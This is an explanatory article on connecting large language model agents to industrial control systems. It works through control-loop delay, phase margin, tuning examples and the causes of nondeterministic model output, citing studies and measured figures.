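# Large language model agents in industrial control: the evidence on safety, determinism and latency

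## How industrial control works and where a language model could enter it

Industrial control is the use of automatic equipment to keep a physical process, such as a chemical reactor or a packaging line, in the condition its operators want. Since 2023, researchers and companies have been connecting large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, to this equipment in the hope of making it more flexible. Conventional automation follows fixed logic, so a factory that often changes its product has to pay specialists to reprogram its equipment. A language model can take an instruction in ordinary words and work out the steps. But control equipment has to respond on time and in the same way every time, and a language model by itself guarantees neither. How much this matters depends on which part of the control system the model is connected to.

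### The control loop

Suppose a factory tank of water has to stay at 60 °C. A thermometer in the tank is the sensor, and an electric heater is the actuator, the device that acts on the process. A controller compares the measured temperature with the setpoint (the target value, here 60 °C) and sets the heater's power. As the water warms, the thermometer registers the change and the controller adjusts the power again. The controller would have little to do without disturbances, such as a rush of cold water into the tank. *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) defines control as actively using the inputs (here, the heater's power) to counteract disturbances so that the outputs (here, the water temperature) stay near their setpoints.

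The standard rule for the controller is PID control, short for proportional, integral and derivative. With e for the error (setpoint minus measurement) and u for the heater power, it reads:

u = Kp · e + Ki · ∫ e dt + Kd · de/dt

Skogestad's history of the controller explains why it has three terms. The first automatic controllers switched on and off, which made the process oscillate. In the 1920s industry moved to the proportional term, which left a steady offset. Suppose the tank needs 40% of full power to stay at 60 °C, and the controller gives 10% of power per degree of error. At 60 °C the error is zero and the heater is off, so the water cools and settles a little less than 4 degrees below the target. Operators used to correct this offset by hand. The integral term corrects it automatically by adding up past error until the offset disappears. The derivative term reacts to how fast the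 error is changing. The Taylor Instrument Company brought out the first general-purpose controller with all three terms in 1939.

Today the rule often runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeats one fixed routine, the scan cycle. *ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026), a paper on proving PLC programs safe, describes the steps in each cycle. The PLC copies all sensor readings into memory at once, so the program works from a snapshot of the plant. It runs the program from beginning to end, then copies the results to the outputs that drive valves, motors and heaters. Finally, it handles network traffic and resets a watchdog timer to confirm that the scan finished properly. A scan typically takes between 1 and 100 milliseconds.

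### Layers and their time scales

A chemical plant may have thousands of measurements and control loops. Engineers divide the work among simple controllers that each handle a few variables, and they arrange these controllers in layers. Each layer is slower than the one below it and passes setpoints down to it. One central controller could in principle run the whole plant, but Skogestad (Control Global, 2011) thought it safe to assume that no normal-sized plant would ever have one, because simple controllers work well enough and take far less effort.

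The regulatory layer consists of the fast loops, mostly PID, that hold levels, pressures and temperatures steady. The supervisory layer above it chooses the setpoints for those loops and switches between control modes. Where this layer is automatic, it often uses model predictive control (MPC), which has been in industrial use since the mid-1970s. At each step an MPC controller uses a mathematical model of the process to forecast the next stretch of operation, and looks for the moves that minimise a cost. For a single variable the cost has the form

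J = Σ [ Q · (y − setpoint)² + R · (Δu)² ]

where y is the forecast value, Δu is the change in the input, and the weights Q and R set the price of missing the target against the price of abrupt moves. Further up, optimisation looks for the most profitable operating point and scheduling decides what to make and when.

Protection is separate from this stack. An interlock is fixed logic that stops equipment when it crosses a hard limit, which engineers call a trip. In the heated tank, a separate switch might cut the heater's power at 85 °C whatever the controller is doing. Hazardous plants also install a safety instrumented system, with sensors, logic and final elements, such as valves, that bring the process to a safe state. The US standards agency NIST notes in its 2023 guide to securing operational technology (computers that act on physical equipment) that such a system is often independent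 of ordinary control, so that it keeps working if ordinary control fails. Some newer products let the two communicate.

| Layer | Task | Typical time scale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlocks and safety systems | Bring equipment to a safe state | Depends on the hazard and the installation | NIST |
| PLC scan | Read inputs, run program, write outputs | 1–100 milliseconds | Dantas and colleagues |
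| Regulatory control | Hold setpoints | Seconds | Control Global |
| Supervisory control | Choose setpoints, switch modes | Minutes | Control Global |
| Local optimisation | Find the best operating point for a unit | An hour | Control Global |
| Site-wide optimisation | Balance the units of a site | A day | Control Global |
| Scheduling | Decide what to produce and when | Weeks | Control Global |

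These figures describe chemical plants. Manufacturing is faster at the lowest level of control. The OPC Foundation's *ISA-95* page, which summarises the standard for linking factory control to business software, gives response times below a second for automatic control. It lists seconds to days for managing production and days to months for business planning.

Control layers work separately only if their speeds differ enough. Skogestad's rule of thumb is a ratio of at least 4, and preferably 10, between the time constants of neighbouring layers. A time constant is the time a simple loop needs to cover 63% of the distance to a new setpoint. After a time t, a loop with time constant τ has covered 1 − e^(−t/τ) of the distance, or 86.5% after two time constants and 98.2% after four. If the upper layer is four times slower, the lower one is therefore practically settled within one of the upper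 layer's time constants. A stability calculation gives the same minimum ratio. If both loops behave as first-order systems, with time constants τ₁ above and τ₂ below, their joint response depends on the roots of τ₁τ₂s² + τ₁s + 1 = 0 and is free of oscillation only when τ₁ is at least 4τ₂. At ratios of about 3 or less, the layers begin to interfere with each other.

An LLM agent that writes setpoints is another upper layer, so it too should change them more slowly than the loop below settles. If it revised a target every few seconds when the loop takes a minute to settle, it would be reacting to the incomplete effects of its own earlier changes.

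Skogestad observes that people often make the decisions above the regulatory layer, and that industrial plants usually have no automatic optimisation layer. This manual work is the most natural place for a language model to enter, since it consists largely of reading trends, logs and procedures and then changing a number, over minutes or hours.

### From plant data to a command

An LLM agent is software in which a large language model reads information about a system, chooses an action, and carries it out or proposes it by using tools, which are functions the surrounding software lets it call. The literature survey *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the agent must act autonomously and a foundation model (the wider class that includes LLMs) must be central to both choosing and executing actions.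 A program that only advises an operator is a borderline case under this definition, although user assistance was among the most common purposes of the systems surveyed.

A large part of any industrial control agent translates between the plant's signals and the text a language model works with. *Control Industrial Automation System with Large Language Model Agents* (Xia, Jazdi and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent built at the University of Stuttgart on a production system with a storage station, conveyors and a robot arm.

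1. A proximity sensor called BG56 detects a carrier at the entrance of a conveyor, and its signal changes.
2. An observer program turns the change into a line of text with a time stamp, following rules that the engineers wrote beforehand. One signal can mean "motor on" to a device and "logistics task starts" to a production planner, so each agent gets wording suited to its task.
3. The software assembles a prompt. It contains the agent's role, a description of the sensors and actuators, the functions the agent may call, the standard operating procedure, recent events, and an instruction to answer in a set format.
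4. The model returns a short structured text with two fields. One gives a reason, namely that a carrier has arrived and should move to the pick-and-place point. The other gives a command: `conveyor_1_run('forward', 13)`.
5. The software extracts the command and calls the function. The conveyor runs forward for the stated time, and the event log records the call, ready for the next prompt.

The reason is useful to an engineer who reads the log later, but the equipment acts on the command alone.

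The callable functions belong to a digital twin, a software model of the plant that stays synchronized with it. (Researchers also run tests on digital twins instead of the plant.) In Xia's doctoral thesis, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), the twin supplies the agent with the state of the system and exposes the operations that the agent may trigger. This limits the agent somewhat, because it can trigger only those operations, but it can still choose a bad time or duration for them.

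### Where the model enters, and with how much authority

The earliest place to use a language model is before the plant runs. An engineer can have a model write the PLC program, then test it and load it, and the PLC runs fixed code with no model involved. Testing is difficult because a PLC program carries values over from one scan to the next and its timers depend on elapsed time, so code that compiles may still open a valve at the wrong moment. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) holds that a test of behaviour must specify the input sequence, the starting state, the passage of time and the scans to be observed.

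During operation, a model can plan production steps. In the Stuttgart system, a manager agent breaks a request, such as fetching a white plastic cylinder from storage, into subtasks. Operator agents then turn the subtasks into function calls. At this stage a model commands equipment directly, although conventional automation still does the switching.

An LLM can control a process less directly by changing its setpoints. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, simulated this with a distillation column, a tower that separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. The LLM sets new target compositions every five minutes and leaves the underlying regulatory loops unchanged.

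The remaining option is for an LLM to advise a human operator. NIST describes ordinary monitoring systems in which sensors generally have no direct connection to any actuator. The readings go to a station where a person analyses them and decides what to do. An LLM at that station can explain an alarm or suggest a setpoint. The Stuttgart system's summarisation agent does a limited version of this by reporting the line's activity to the user.

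Three levels of authority cover the cases in which the model is active while the plant runs:

- **Advisory role.** The model's output changes nothing in the plant unless a person acts on it. A slow answer wastes the operator's time. A wrong one does damage if the operator believes it.
- **Bounded supervisory authority.** The model may itself change listed setpoints or start approved procedures, within fixed limits. The regulatory layer will then hold a poor setpoint as diligently as a good one. Ranges on individual setpoints may also be too weak a limit, since two values that are each acceptable can be a bad combination.
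- **Direct actuation.** The model commands motors, valves or heaters. If it makes a mistake, only the checks in the control software and the interlocks stand between that mistake and the equipment.

The same model with nearly the same prompt could fill any of these roles, because they differ in the permissions and connections around the model. Whether a model is safe for industrial control therefore depends partly on what it is allowed to change.

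### What determinism means to a control engineer

A control engineer calls a system deterministic when the same inputs give the same outputs within a guaranteed time. A system can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

According to Rockwell Automation's documentation page *Execution Rules*, when a cycle exceeds its specified time, the controller still completes it but sets an overrun flag, and the application "no longer runs in real time". The outputs may all be correct but late. Nobody would notice a delay of a few milliseconds in the heated tank, but a cutter that has to meet a moving sheet would spoil the sheet.

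The reverse case would be an LLM agent that always answers within two seconds but, from identical data, recommends 58 °C on one run and 62 °C on the next. A stricter time limit would not make its recommendations more repeatable, nor would making its wording repeatable by itself make it faster.

A PLC program is deterministic if the same inputs and stored values always produce the same outputs. Dantas and colleagues treat the program as a function that acts, once per scan, on the input snapshot and the saved values, which lets their software prove that a property holds over every future scan. The proof first shows that no violation occurs in the first k scans, then that any k safe scans in a row must lead to another safe one. This requires a program compact enough for the tool to represent its state in full. A language model with billions of parameters is far too large for this method, which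 is one reason designers put the guarantees into fixed checks around the model. A deterministic program can still contain a mistake, which it will repeat on every scan.

Timing requirements are looser at higher levels of the control hierarchy. NIST says that the acceptable delay and jitter (variation in delay) depend on the installation, and that engineers must state explicitly what "real time" means for theirs. According to the OPC Foundation, information counts as real-time in production management if it arrives a few seconds after the event, and in business planning if it arrives within a few hours of the end of a shift. An agent with a five-minute slot has time to reason for a while, and if it misses the slot, the old setpoint can stay in force. The need for repeatability relaxes less, because an engineer investigating a spoiled batch still has to establish why the setpoint moved.

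### The kinds of evidence

Most published work on such agents is at an early stage. Henkel and colleagues screened 2,341 publications and kept 88. Three quarters of these were at levels 4 to 6 of the nine-level technology readiness scale, which cover prototypes and early validation. Only eight (9.1%) offered evidence oriented towards deployment.

Calculation can show how a given delay affects a control loop, if the assumed process resembles the real one. In simulation, researchers can repeat the same disturbance many times and provoke faults that nobody would risk in a working plant. They can also make clean comparisons, such as testing the same agent with and without a safety gate, a check outside the model that allows or blocks each proposed action. The results are shown only for the simulated process and the model tested. Rosenthal states that the headline findings concern one column and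 one LLM, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Tests on laboratory equipment include real sensors, moving parts and network delays, usually on a small scale. Benchmarks of generated PLC code test whether programs behave as specified on a fixed set of tasks, but they provide less information about plants whose requirements are not fully written down. Of these methods, only a trial in a working plant tests the model, the operators and the production process together. Its results are also the hardest to interpret, because there is rarely an identical plant running without the model for comparison, and the rare faults that matter most for safety may not occur during the trial.

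## What added delay does to a control loop

Every control loop has some delay. In the heated tank, the thermometer might sit in the outlet pipe, so warmer water takes a few seconds to reach it. The time between a control action and its first visible effect is called the dead time. An LLM agent inside the loop lengthens this dead time, because the heater stays at its old power while the model generates its output.

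A late correction can be worse than none. Suppose the water temperature swings slowly above and below 60 °C. When the water is too warm, the controller cuts the power. If the cut takes effect half a cycle later, the water is already too cold, and the cut cools it further. The controller then raises the power, but the extra heat arrives when the water is warm again. If each correction changes the temperature by more than the swing that caused it, the swings grow.

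### Phase lag and phase margin

Engineers call the lateness of a correction, measured as a fraction of a swing, its phase lag. A full swing is 360°, so a correction that arrives half a swing late has a lag of 180°. A delay of T seconds adds a lag of ωT radians, where ω is the frequency of the swing in radians per second and one radian is about 57.3°. The same delay therefore adds more lag when the swing is faster. For example, a five-second delay adds 30° of lag to a one-minute swing and 180° to a ten-second swing.

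Lag alone does not make a loop unstable; the correction must also be strong enough. Most loops correct slow swings strongly and fast ones weakly. In between lies the crossover frequency ωc, at which the correction is exactly as large as the swing. The phase margin, as defined in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Stability Margins*, is the additional lag that would bring the total to 180° at that frequency. A pure delay leaves ωc unchanged, so another set of MIT OpenCourseWare notes gives its effect as a subtraction:

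new phase margin = old phase margin − ωc · T

### A worked example

Take a process with gain 1, a time constant of 40 s and a dead time of 5 s. In a heater, gain 1 could mean that one more percent of power eventually raises the temperature by one degree. Skogestad and Grimholt (2012), in *The SIMC Method for Smooth PID Controller Tuning*, give a simple rule for setting a PI controller, the version of PID without the derivative term. With process gain k, time constant τ and dead time θ, the rule is:

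Kc = τ / [k(τc + θ)]  and  τI = the smaller of τ and 4(τc + θ)

Kc is the proportional gain, and τI, the integral time, sets how quickly the controller removes a lasting offset. The engineer chooses τc, the desired closed-loop time constant. For tight control, the recommended choice is τc = θ, which is 5 s here. That gives Kc = 40/10 = 4 and τI = 40 s.

With these settings the controller cancels the 40-second lag of the process, leaving an integrator with a gain of Kc/τI = 0.1 per second, followed by the 5-second delay. The crossover frequency is 0.1 radians per second, a period of about 63 s. An integrator always lags by 90°, and the dead time adds 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 radians, or 28.6°. The phase margin is therefore 180 − 90 − 28.6 = 61.4°, or 1.07 radians. Dividing the phase margin by the crossover frequency gives the extra delay that would reduce the margin to zero, 1.07/0.1 = 10.7 s, which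 is 2.14 times the original dead time.

A loop that close to the limit would oscillate for a long time after every disturbance. Skogestad and Grimholt cite 30° as a typical minimum phase margin, and this loop's margin falls to 30° after only 5.5 s of extra delay.

*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) measured a mean response time of 34 s when LLM agents controlled two laboratory heaters. Adding this delay to the loop makes it unstable with the old settings. An engineer can restore stability and the 61.4° margin by applying the same rule to a dead time of 39 s, which lowers Kc to 40/78 = 0.51, but the controller is then much weaker. After a lasting load disturbance, such as a colder inflow, the accumulated error is proportional to τI/Kc, which rises from 10 to 78. If the colder inflow would cool the tank by 10 °C without control, the accumulated error grows from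 100 to 780 degree-seconds. The simulated errors that Skogestad and Grimholt report for processes with similar proportions agree with this formula to within about 2%.

Better tuning cannot recover most of the loss, because the first correction doesn't affect the temperature until one full dead time after it starts to fall. In that time the disturbance reaches 1 − e^(−5/40), or 12%, of its full effect with a dead time of 5 s, and 62% with a dead time of 39 s. The tank is therefore 6.2 °C too cold instead of 1.2 °C before any correction can take effect.

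### Acting at intervals, and not always on time

An agent usually acts at intervals, and its last command stays in force until the next one. Skogestad and Grimholt count half the sampling interval as extra delay, since the command in force is on average half an interval old. An agent that answers in 4 s and acts every 10 s therefore adds about 9 s of delay, which leaves a phase margin of about 10° in the worked example with its original settings. If an upset begins just after a reading, the agent responds only after a full interval plus the time it takes to answer.

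Response times also vary. Suppose an engineer has tuned the loop for an agent that takes 4 s, for a total dead time of 9 s. By the 2.14 rule, the loop stays stable with up to another 19 s of delay. If 19 answers out of 20 take 4 s and the last takes 70 s, the mean is 7.3 s, well within that margin. But during the 70-second wait the heater stays at its old power, and a new disturbance reaches 83% of its full effect. One such wait does not make the loop unstable in the strict sense, because prompt answers afterwards can restore control. Several in a row can make it unstable, and an overloaded server may well cause such a run.

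The engineer could tune for the slowest answer, but this would also weaken the controller in every ordinary cycle. The other option is to set a deadline after which the software discards the answer and keeps the previous command. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in networked control, compare a timed-out model call to a lost data packet, which control theory already has methods to handle. The deadline keeps stale answers from reaching the plant but doesn't correct the disturbance, so something else has to hold the process in the meantime.

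### Where an agent's response time goes

The delay starts before the model receives anything. If the agent reads a one-minute average, its information is already about half a minute old. The model then reads the prompt and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

A model usually spends less time reading the prompt than writing the answer, because it can process the whole prompt in parallel but has to generate each new token after the ones it depends on. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) reports that reading took less than 23% of response time for DeerFlow, a research agent with long prompts, and 4% on average for the other applications. In *Cassandra* (2026), writing took 98% of the time on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card that a plant could run on site, even when the prompt and the answer were equally long.

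The delay depends largely on the length of the answer, and most of that length can be reasoning that is never sent to the plant. In eight customer-service episodes in *Exstill* (2026), reasoning made up 86% of the tokens an agent wrote. The reasoning models tested in *Cassandra* wrote about three to five times as much as their ordinary counterparts. According to *Exstill*, a small model on a graphics processor serving one conversation needs about 2 milliseconds per token, so a turn of a thousand tokens takes two to three seconds. The software has to wait for the whole turn because the command comes at the end.

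Tool calls also add delay. In *JS²* (2026), the model accounted for 60% to 72% of the total time in web-search tasks and 99.9% in coding, where the tools ran quickly. *SPORK* (2026) reports that the median tool call in a web-browsing benchmark took 1.19 s, but the 95th percentile was 70 s. If an agent makes three independent calls per decision, about one decision in seven would include a call that takes at least 70 s. Queries to a plant database should have fewer long delays than calls to the open web, but an engineer would have to measure them.

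Network distance adds little delay by comparison. *Held While Waiting* (2026) describes 50 calls to Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, from a client with a network round trip of about 200 milliseconds. The median call took 4.23 s, so distance accounted for about a twentieth of it. Queues on a shared server can add far more delay. In both *JS²* and the XPerf measurements, waiting took a growing share of response time as load rose, and a plant can't control how many other customers are using a hosted service at the same time.

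Each retry repeats most of these delays, because the model has to read and write again when a checker rejects its answer. In the XPerf measurements, the longest response times came mainly from agents that kept issuing calls without making progress, which a fixed limit on attempts would prevent.

### What faster models save and cost

An obvious remedy is to run a smaller model on the plant's own hardware. In *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-1.5B to choose heating and cooling actions in a simulated room. Vyas and Mercangöz compared models on a different task, finding a route from a fault state to normal operation through diagrams of 4 to 25 states.

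| Task | Model | Response time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call, answer limit 48–1,536 tokens | Claude Haiku 4.5, hosted | 4.23 s (median) | *Held While Waiting* |
| Heating or cooling decision, with retries | GPT-4o, hosted | 4.50 s (mean) | Wang and colleagues |
| Same | DeepSeek-V3, hosted | 6.28 s (mean) | Wang and colleagues |
| Same | Trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, local | 3.84 s (mean) | Wang and colleagues |
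| Recovery route, with retries | GPT-4o, hosted | 2.7–4.3 s (means by diagram size) | Vyas and Mercangöz |
| Same | Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), local | 4.0–36.9 s (means by diagram size) | Vyas and Mercangöz |

The hosted models in the table are no longer the newest, and the tasks differ, so only the comparisons within a task are meaningful. The small Qwen model was 0.66 s faster than GPT-4o, which is not much for a model of that size, partly because it needed more retries (0.38 per decision against 0.16). It chose the correct action in 96.7% of cases, more often than GPT-4o (93.1%) and less often than DeepSeek-V3 (98.5%). It needed its training to reach that accuracy, since the original Qwen model chose correctly in 39.5% of cases in separate runs.

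The checker in this experiment contained the correct rule and supplied the answer if the retries ran out. A plant could run that rule directly for this task, in far less than a second. The experiment does show that a small model can learn such rules. Wang and colleagues report only mean times and leave the variation and the slowest cases for later measurement.

A small model can end up slower if it has to retry often. On the largest diagrams, Llama 3.2 averaged 3.6 retries and nearly 37 s, and found a valid route in only 30% of cases. GPT-4o found one in every case within the five retries allowed.

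Response time can also be cut without changing the model. Operators can cache the unchanging part of a prompt, such as a plant agent's role and operating procedures. But *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026), a study of serving records, found that response time grew in proportion to the length of the output and hardly depended on the length of the input, so caching shortens a step that already takes little time. Speculative decoding speeds up the output itself, by having a method that needs less computation draft several tokens for the main model to check together. *AgentSpec* (2026) reports that its version shortened the slowest tenth and hundredth of responses in a coding workflow by factors of up to 1.47 and 1.39. A reduction of that size would cut a 30-second wait to about 20 seconds, which is still too long for the loop in the worked example.

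Storing finished plans would save much more time. If a model writes a response to each foreseeable fault and engineers check it in advance, ordinary software can retrieve it in milliseconds. But a stored plan may not fit the fault at hand, and someone has to write the conditions for using it. For an unforeseen fault, the software still has to call the model, which brings back the full delay.

### A slow supervisor above fast loops

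The model's delay causes far less difficulty if the model only chooses setpoints and a PI controller runs the fast loop. When cold water rushes into the tank, the controller responds as soon as the thermometer registers the change, even if the model is still working on an answer. The model's delay is outside the fast loop, so it doesn't reduce that loop's phase margin.

Du and Chan recommend this arrangement, with the model working over seconds to minutes. They reason that if the inner loop can absorb limited disturbances and the model's errors are also limited, the process will stay within some distance of where it should be. That distance grows with the errors and with the time between calls to the model. They call this a design template, not a theorem, and name the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem. The limit on errors is the harder condition to establish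 for a language model.

The supervisor also closes its own loop if it adjusts setpoints based on the results, for instance by changing the tank temperature until product quality is right. The usual ratio of 4 to 10 between layers then applies. *Five Rules*, a university handout on tuning, sets a minimum of 5. Skogestad explains that the upper end of the range allows for process changes that slow the inner loop or speed up the outer one, though a very large ratio uses up time that other layers may need.

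For an LLM supervisor, delay may set a tighter limit than the ratio. In the worked example, the inner loop has a time constant of 5 s, so a ratio of 10 would allow the supervisor a time constant of 50 s. But if the agent acts every 60 s and can take 30 s to answer, its effective delay is about 70 s: 30 s for the answer, 30 s for half the interval and about 10 s for the inner loop. By the SIMC rule, its time constant should then be at least 70 s. Correcting a quality error would take about 70 + 4 × 70 = 350 s, or about six minutes, before counting any lag in the quality measurement. This is acceptable for many supervisory tasks, which Rosenthal describes as running on a cycle of five to fifteen minutes.

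Some upsets develop too quickly for such a supervisor, because the process can reach a limit before the agent's action takes effect. In the worst case, the same agent needs 95 s: 60 s until the next reading, 30 s for the answer and 5 s of dead time. Suppose a fault heats the water in spite of the controller. If the temperature rises by 0.1 °C per second, it takes 250 s to go from 60 °C to the interlock at 85 °C, and the agent has time to start a cooling procedure. At 0.5 °C per second it takes 50 s, and the interlock trips first. Compressor surge, a reversal of flow that can wreck the machine, develops within seconds, which is too fast for a language model to respond.

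Skogestad advises moving hard limits that need tight control down into the regulatory layer. When a slower supervisory layer has to enforce a limit, the plant must run further from it, with a safety margin called backoff that grows with the delay. Since the most profitable operating point is often right at a limit, the delay often reduces profit even when nothing goes wrong.

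## Why the same plant data can produce different answers

An LLM supervisor that always responds on time may still produce different setpoints from the same readings. Henkel and colleagues found that output instability and latency are among the most widely reported limitations of industrial agents.

A language model can give different answers to the same plant data for four reasons. The software may pick tokens at random. The processor may round its sums differently. The company hosting the model may change the model or the text it adds to the prompt. Or someone may reword the prompt without changing its meaning. The remedies differ, so an engineer who sees two different answers has to find the cause.

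### Random sampling of tokens

At each step, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose the model supervising the heated tank is about to write a setpoint. There are only two candidates, "60" and "62", and "60" scores one point higher. At a sampling temperature of 1.0, the software writes "62" in 27% of cases, at 0.6 in 16% and at 0.3 in 3%. At 0 it always writes "60". A seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, is meant to make the random choices repeatable.

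Rosenthal measured how much these settings matter on the simulated distillation column. The agent, which used Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super, ran with 45 combinations of settings: five temperatures from 0 to 1.0, three values of top-p (a cut-off that removes unlikely tokens before the draw) and three reasoning modes (off, or on with a budget of 1,024 or 4,096 tokens). Each combination ran with five seeds, for a total of 225 runs, scored by how far and for how long the products strayed from their target purities. With reasoning off, the error was close to zero at temperatures of 0, 0.3 and 0.6, but performance dropped sharply at 0.8 and became unstable at 1.0. Reasoning with the 4,096-token budget restored performance at 1.0.

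Rosenthal chose a temperature of 0.3 for this model, well below the drop at 0.8. A temperature of 0 risked repetitive text in long answers. Five more seeds at 0.3 brought the total to ten, and all ten errors agreed to seven significant figures. The mean error was about 0.0000006, and Rosenthal accepted anything below 0.01.

The results were highly repeatable, but the test was narrow. Every run used the same scenario at the column's normal operating point, where an agent can probably do well by restating the target. The figures also describe how the column behaved, so the agent's written reasons could have varied without affecting them.

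The study's main model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ran at a temperature of 1.0, where runs with the same seed diverged. Rosenthal therefore compared the distributions over ten seeds rather than matching runs by seed. Runs with the same seed can diverge because the same random number can select a different token if the probabilities have shifted slightly. On a shared server, the same seed may not even produce the same random numbers. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. Seeded answers changed in all 20 tests in which one other request in the same group used a different sampling method.

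### Rounding and the load on the server

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but answers from ordinary servers still vary because of rounding. Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of significant digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result.

Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right, it gets 100.4, rounds to 100, and loses the other two 0.4s in the same way, so the total is 100. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 100 and 0.8, and their sum of 100.8 rounds to 101. Real processors keep more digits but have the same problem. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

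For every token, a language model computes many long sums on a graphics processor, which divides the work among its cores. How it divides the work depends on the batch, the group of requests that the server handles together. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with sums of four numbers. With only one request, the processor splits the sum into two pairs to keep two cores busy. With four requests, each core adds whole sums from left to right. These are the two orders of addition in the three-digit example. A plant's request can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how many other customers' requests are running at the same time.

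Thinking Machines Lab ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data and got identical bits each time. It therefore rejects a common explanation, that the cores finish in an unpredictable order, as the main cause of differing answers. The calculation is repeatable for a given batch, but a customer can't see or choose the batch.

A plant with its own server and a single agent avoids most but not all of this. Xin and colleagues point out that reusing a cached prompt also regroups the sums. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (*BlockLock*, 2026) found that a default routine on Nvidia's H100 processor produced different outputs even when a request ran alone, until they disabled the routine.

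Rounding changes the text only where two tokens are nearly tied. In the H100 test, one score moved from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th step. That reversed the order of two tokens, and the rest of the answer diverged. Thinking Machines Lab asked the model Qwen3-235B for 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

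After such a split, the texts seldom match again. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. Typically, the two outputs matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but for almost none between the first and the second. An agent that reasons at length before giving a command therefore has more chances to diverge than one that writes only the command.

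Many of these differences don't change the final answer. Xin and colleagues gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems under three levels of server load. Qwen3-30B's text changed on 790 problems and its answer changed on 33 (2.5%). Llama-3.1-70B's text changed on 484 and its answer on 16 (1.2%). Qi and colleagues tested function calls, which are closer to what an industrial agent does. When they changed the batch, the model wrote a different call for two of 188 requests.

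Users cannot always set the temperature to zero either. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task. They wanted to use zero throughout, but users could not change the temperature of the reasoning models. Consistency was modest across all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

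### Batch-invariant inference and its price

The direct way to prevent rounding differences is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which engineers call batch-invariant inference. When Thinking Machines Lab used it, all 1,000 answers were identical. This method is slower because the processor can no longer divide the work in the fastest way for each batch. On a shared server, it also slows other users' requests. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second for eleven ordinary requests, and about 415 when one of the eleven had to be deterministic.

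Several groups have since found methods with less overhead. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone, then pad the batch with dummy entries to keep its size constant. Qi and colleagues fix the shape of the batch and the protected request's position in it. Gond and colleagues let the server generate tokens quickly, then recheck them in fixed-size blocks and redo any that differ. Xin and colleagues keep the fast routines but prevent the batch from affecting which one is used.

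| Method | Measured cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early batch-invariant routines | 42 s instead of 26 s for 1,000 short answers | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Deterministic modes of two serving programs | 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token | Xin and colleagues |
| Dummy entries, constant batch size | 32.6 ms per step, against 19.4 ms normally and 88.4 ms with batch-invariant routines | Zhao and colleagues |
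| Fixed batch shape | 0.5–0.8% more latency than ordinary batching in PyTorch | Qi and colleagues |
| Fixed choice of routines | 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token | Xin and colleagues |

The tests used different models and hardware, so the rows give only a rough ranking. The choice of method can still determine whether a supervisor responds within a five-minute slot. If writing takes nearly all of a 30-second response, a slowdown factor of 10.3 lengthens the response to just over five minutes, while a factor of 1.17 lengthens it to 35 seconds.

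Zhao and colleagues also exclude from the guarantee any change to the hardware, software version, number format or number of processors sharing the model. A plant that replaces a graphics card may therefore get different answers and should rerun its tests.

### Changes behind the same model name

A plant that uses a hosted model depends on the host to keep the model unchanged. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, monitored 53 endpoints (a model as offered by a particular host) for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. In one case, the host's change log showed that requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had been redirected to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The other changes may have been less drastic, since the method also detects changes in hardware or software.

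Hosts often offer endpoints pinned to a model version, but according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), third parties mostly do not monitor them. Two hosts may also serve the same published model differently. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports differences in model variant, speed and how much text the model can read at once. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site for comparing models, warns that some hosts may use lower-precision versions without saying so.

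Rosenthal's study shows how easily a careful user can miss such a difference. It fixed the model, sampling settings, seeds and host, and barred the routing service from switching hosts. It also set reasoning to off in its requests to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but the host's chat template, the fixed text that wraps each request before it reaches the model, did not apply the setting, and the responses still contained reasoning. The main results therefore describe a model that reasoned before every decision. They also can't show how much of the difference between DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Nemotron-3-Super comes from the models themselves, because the temperature and reasoning mode differed too.

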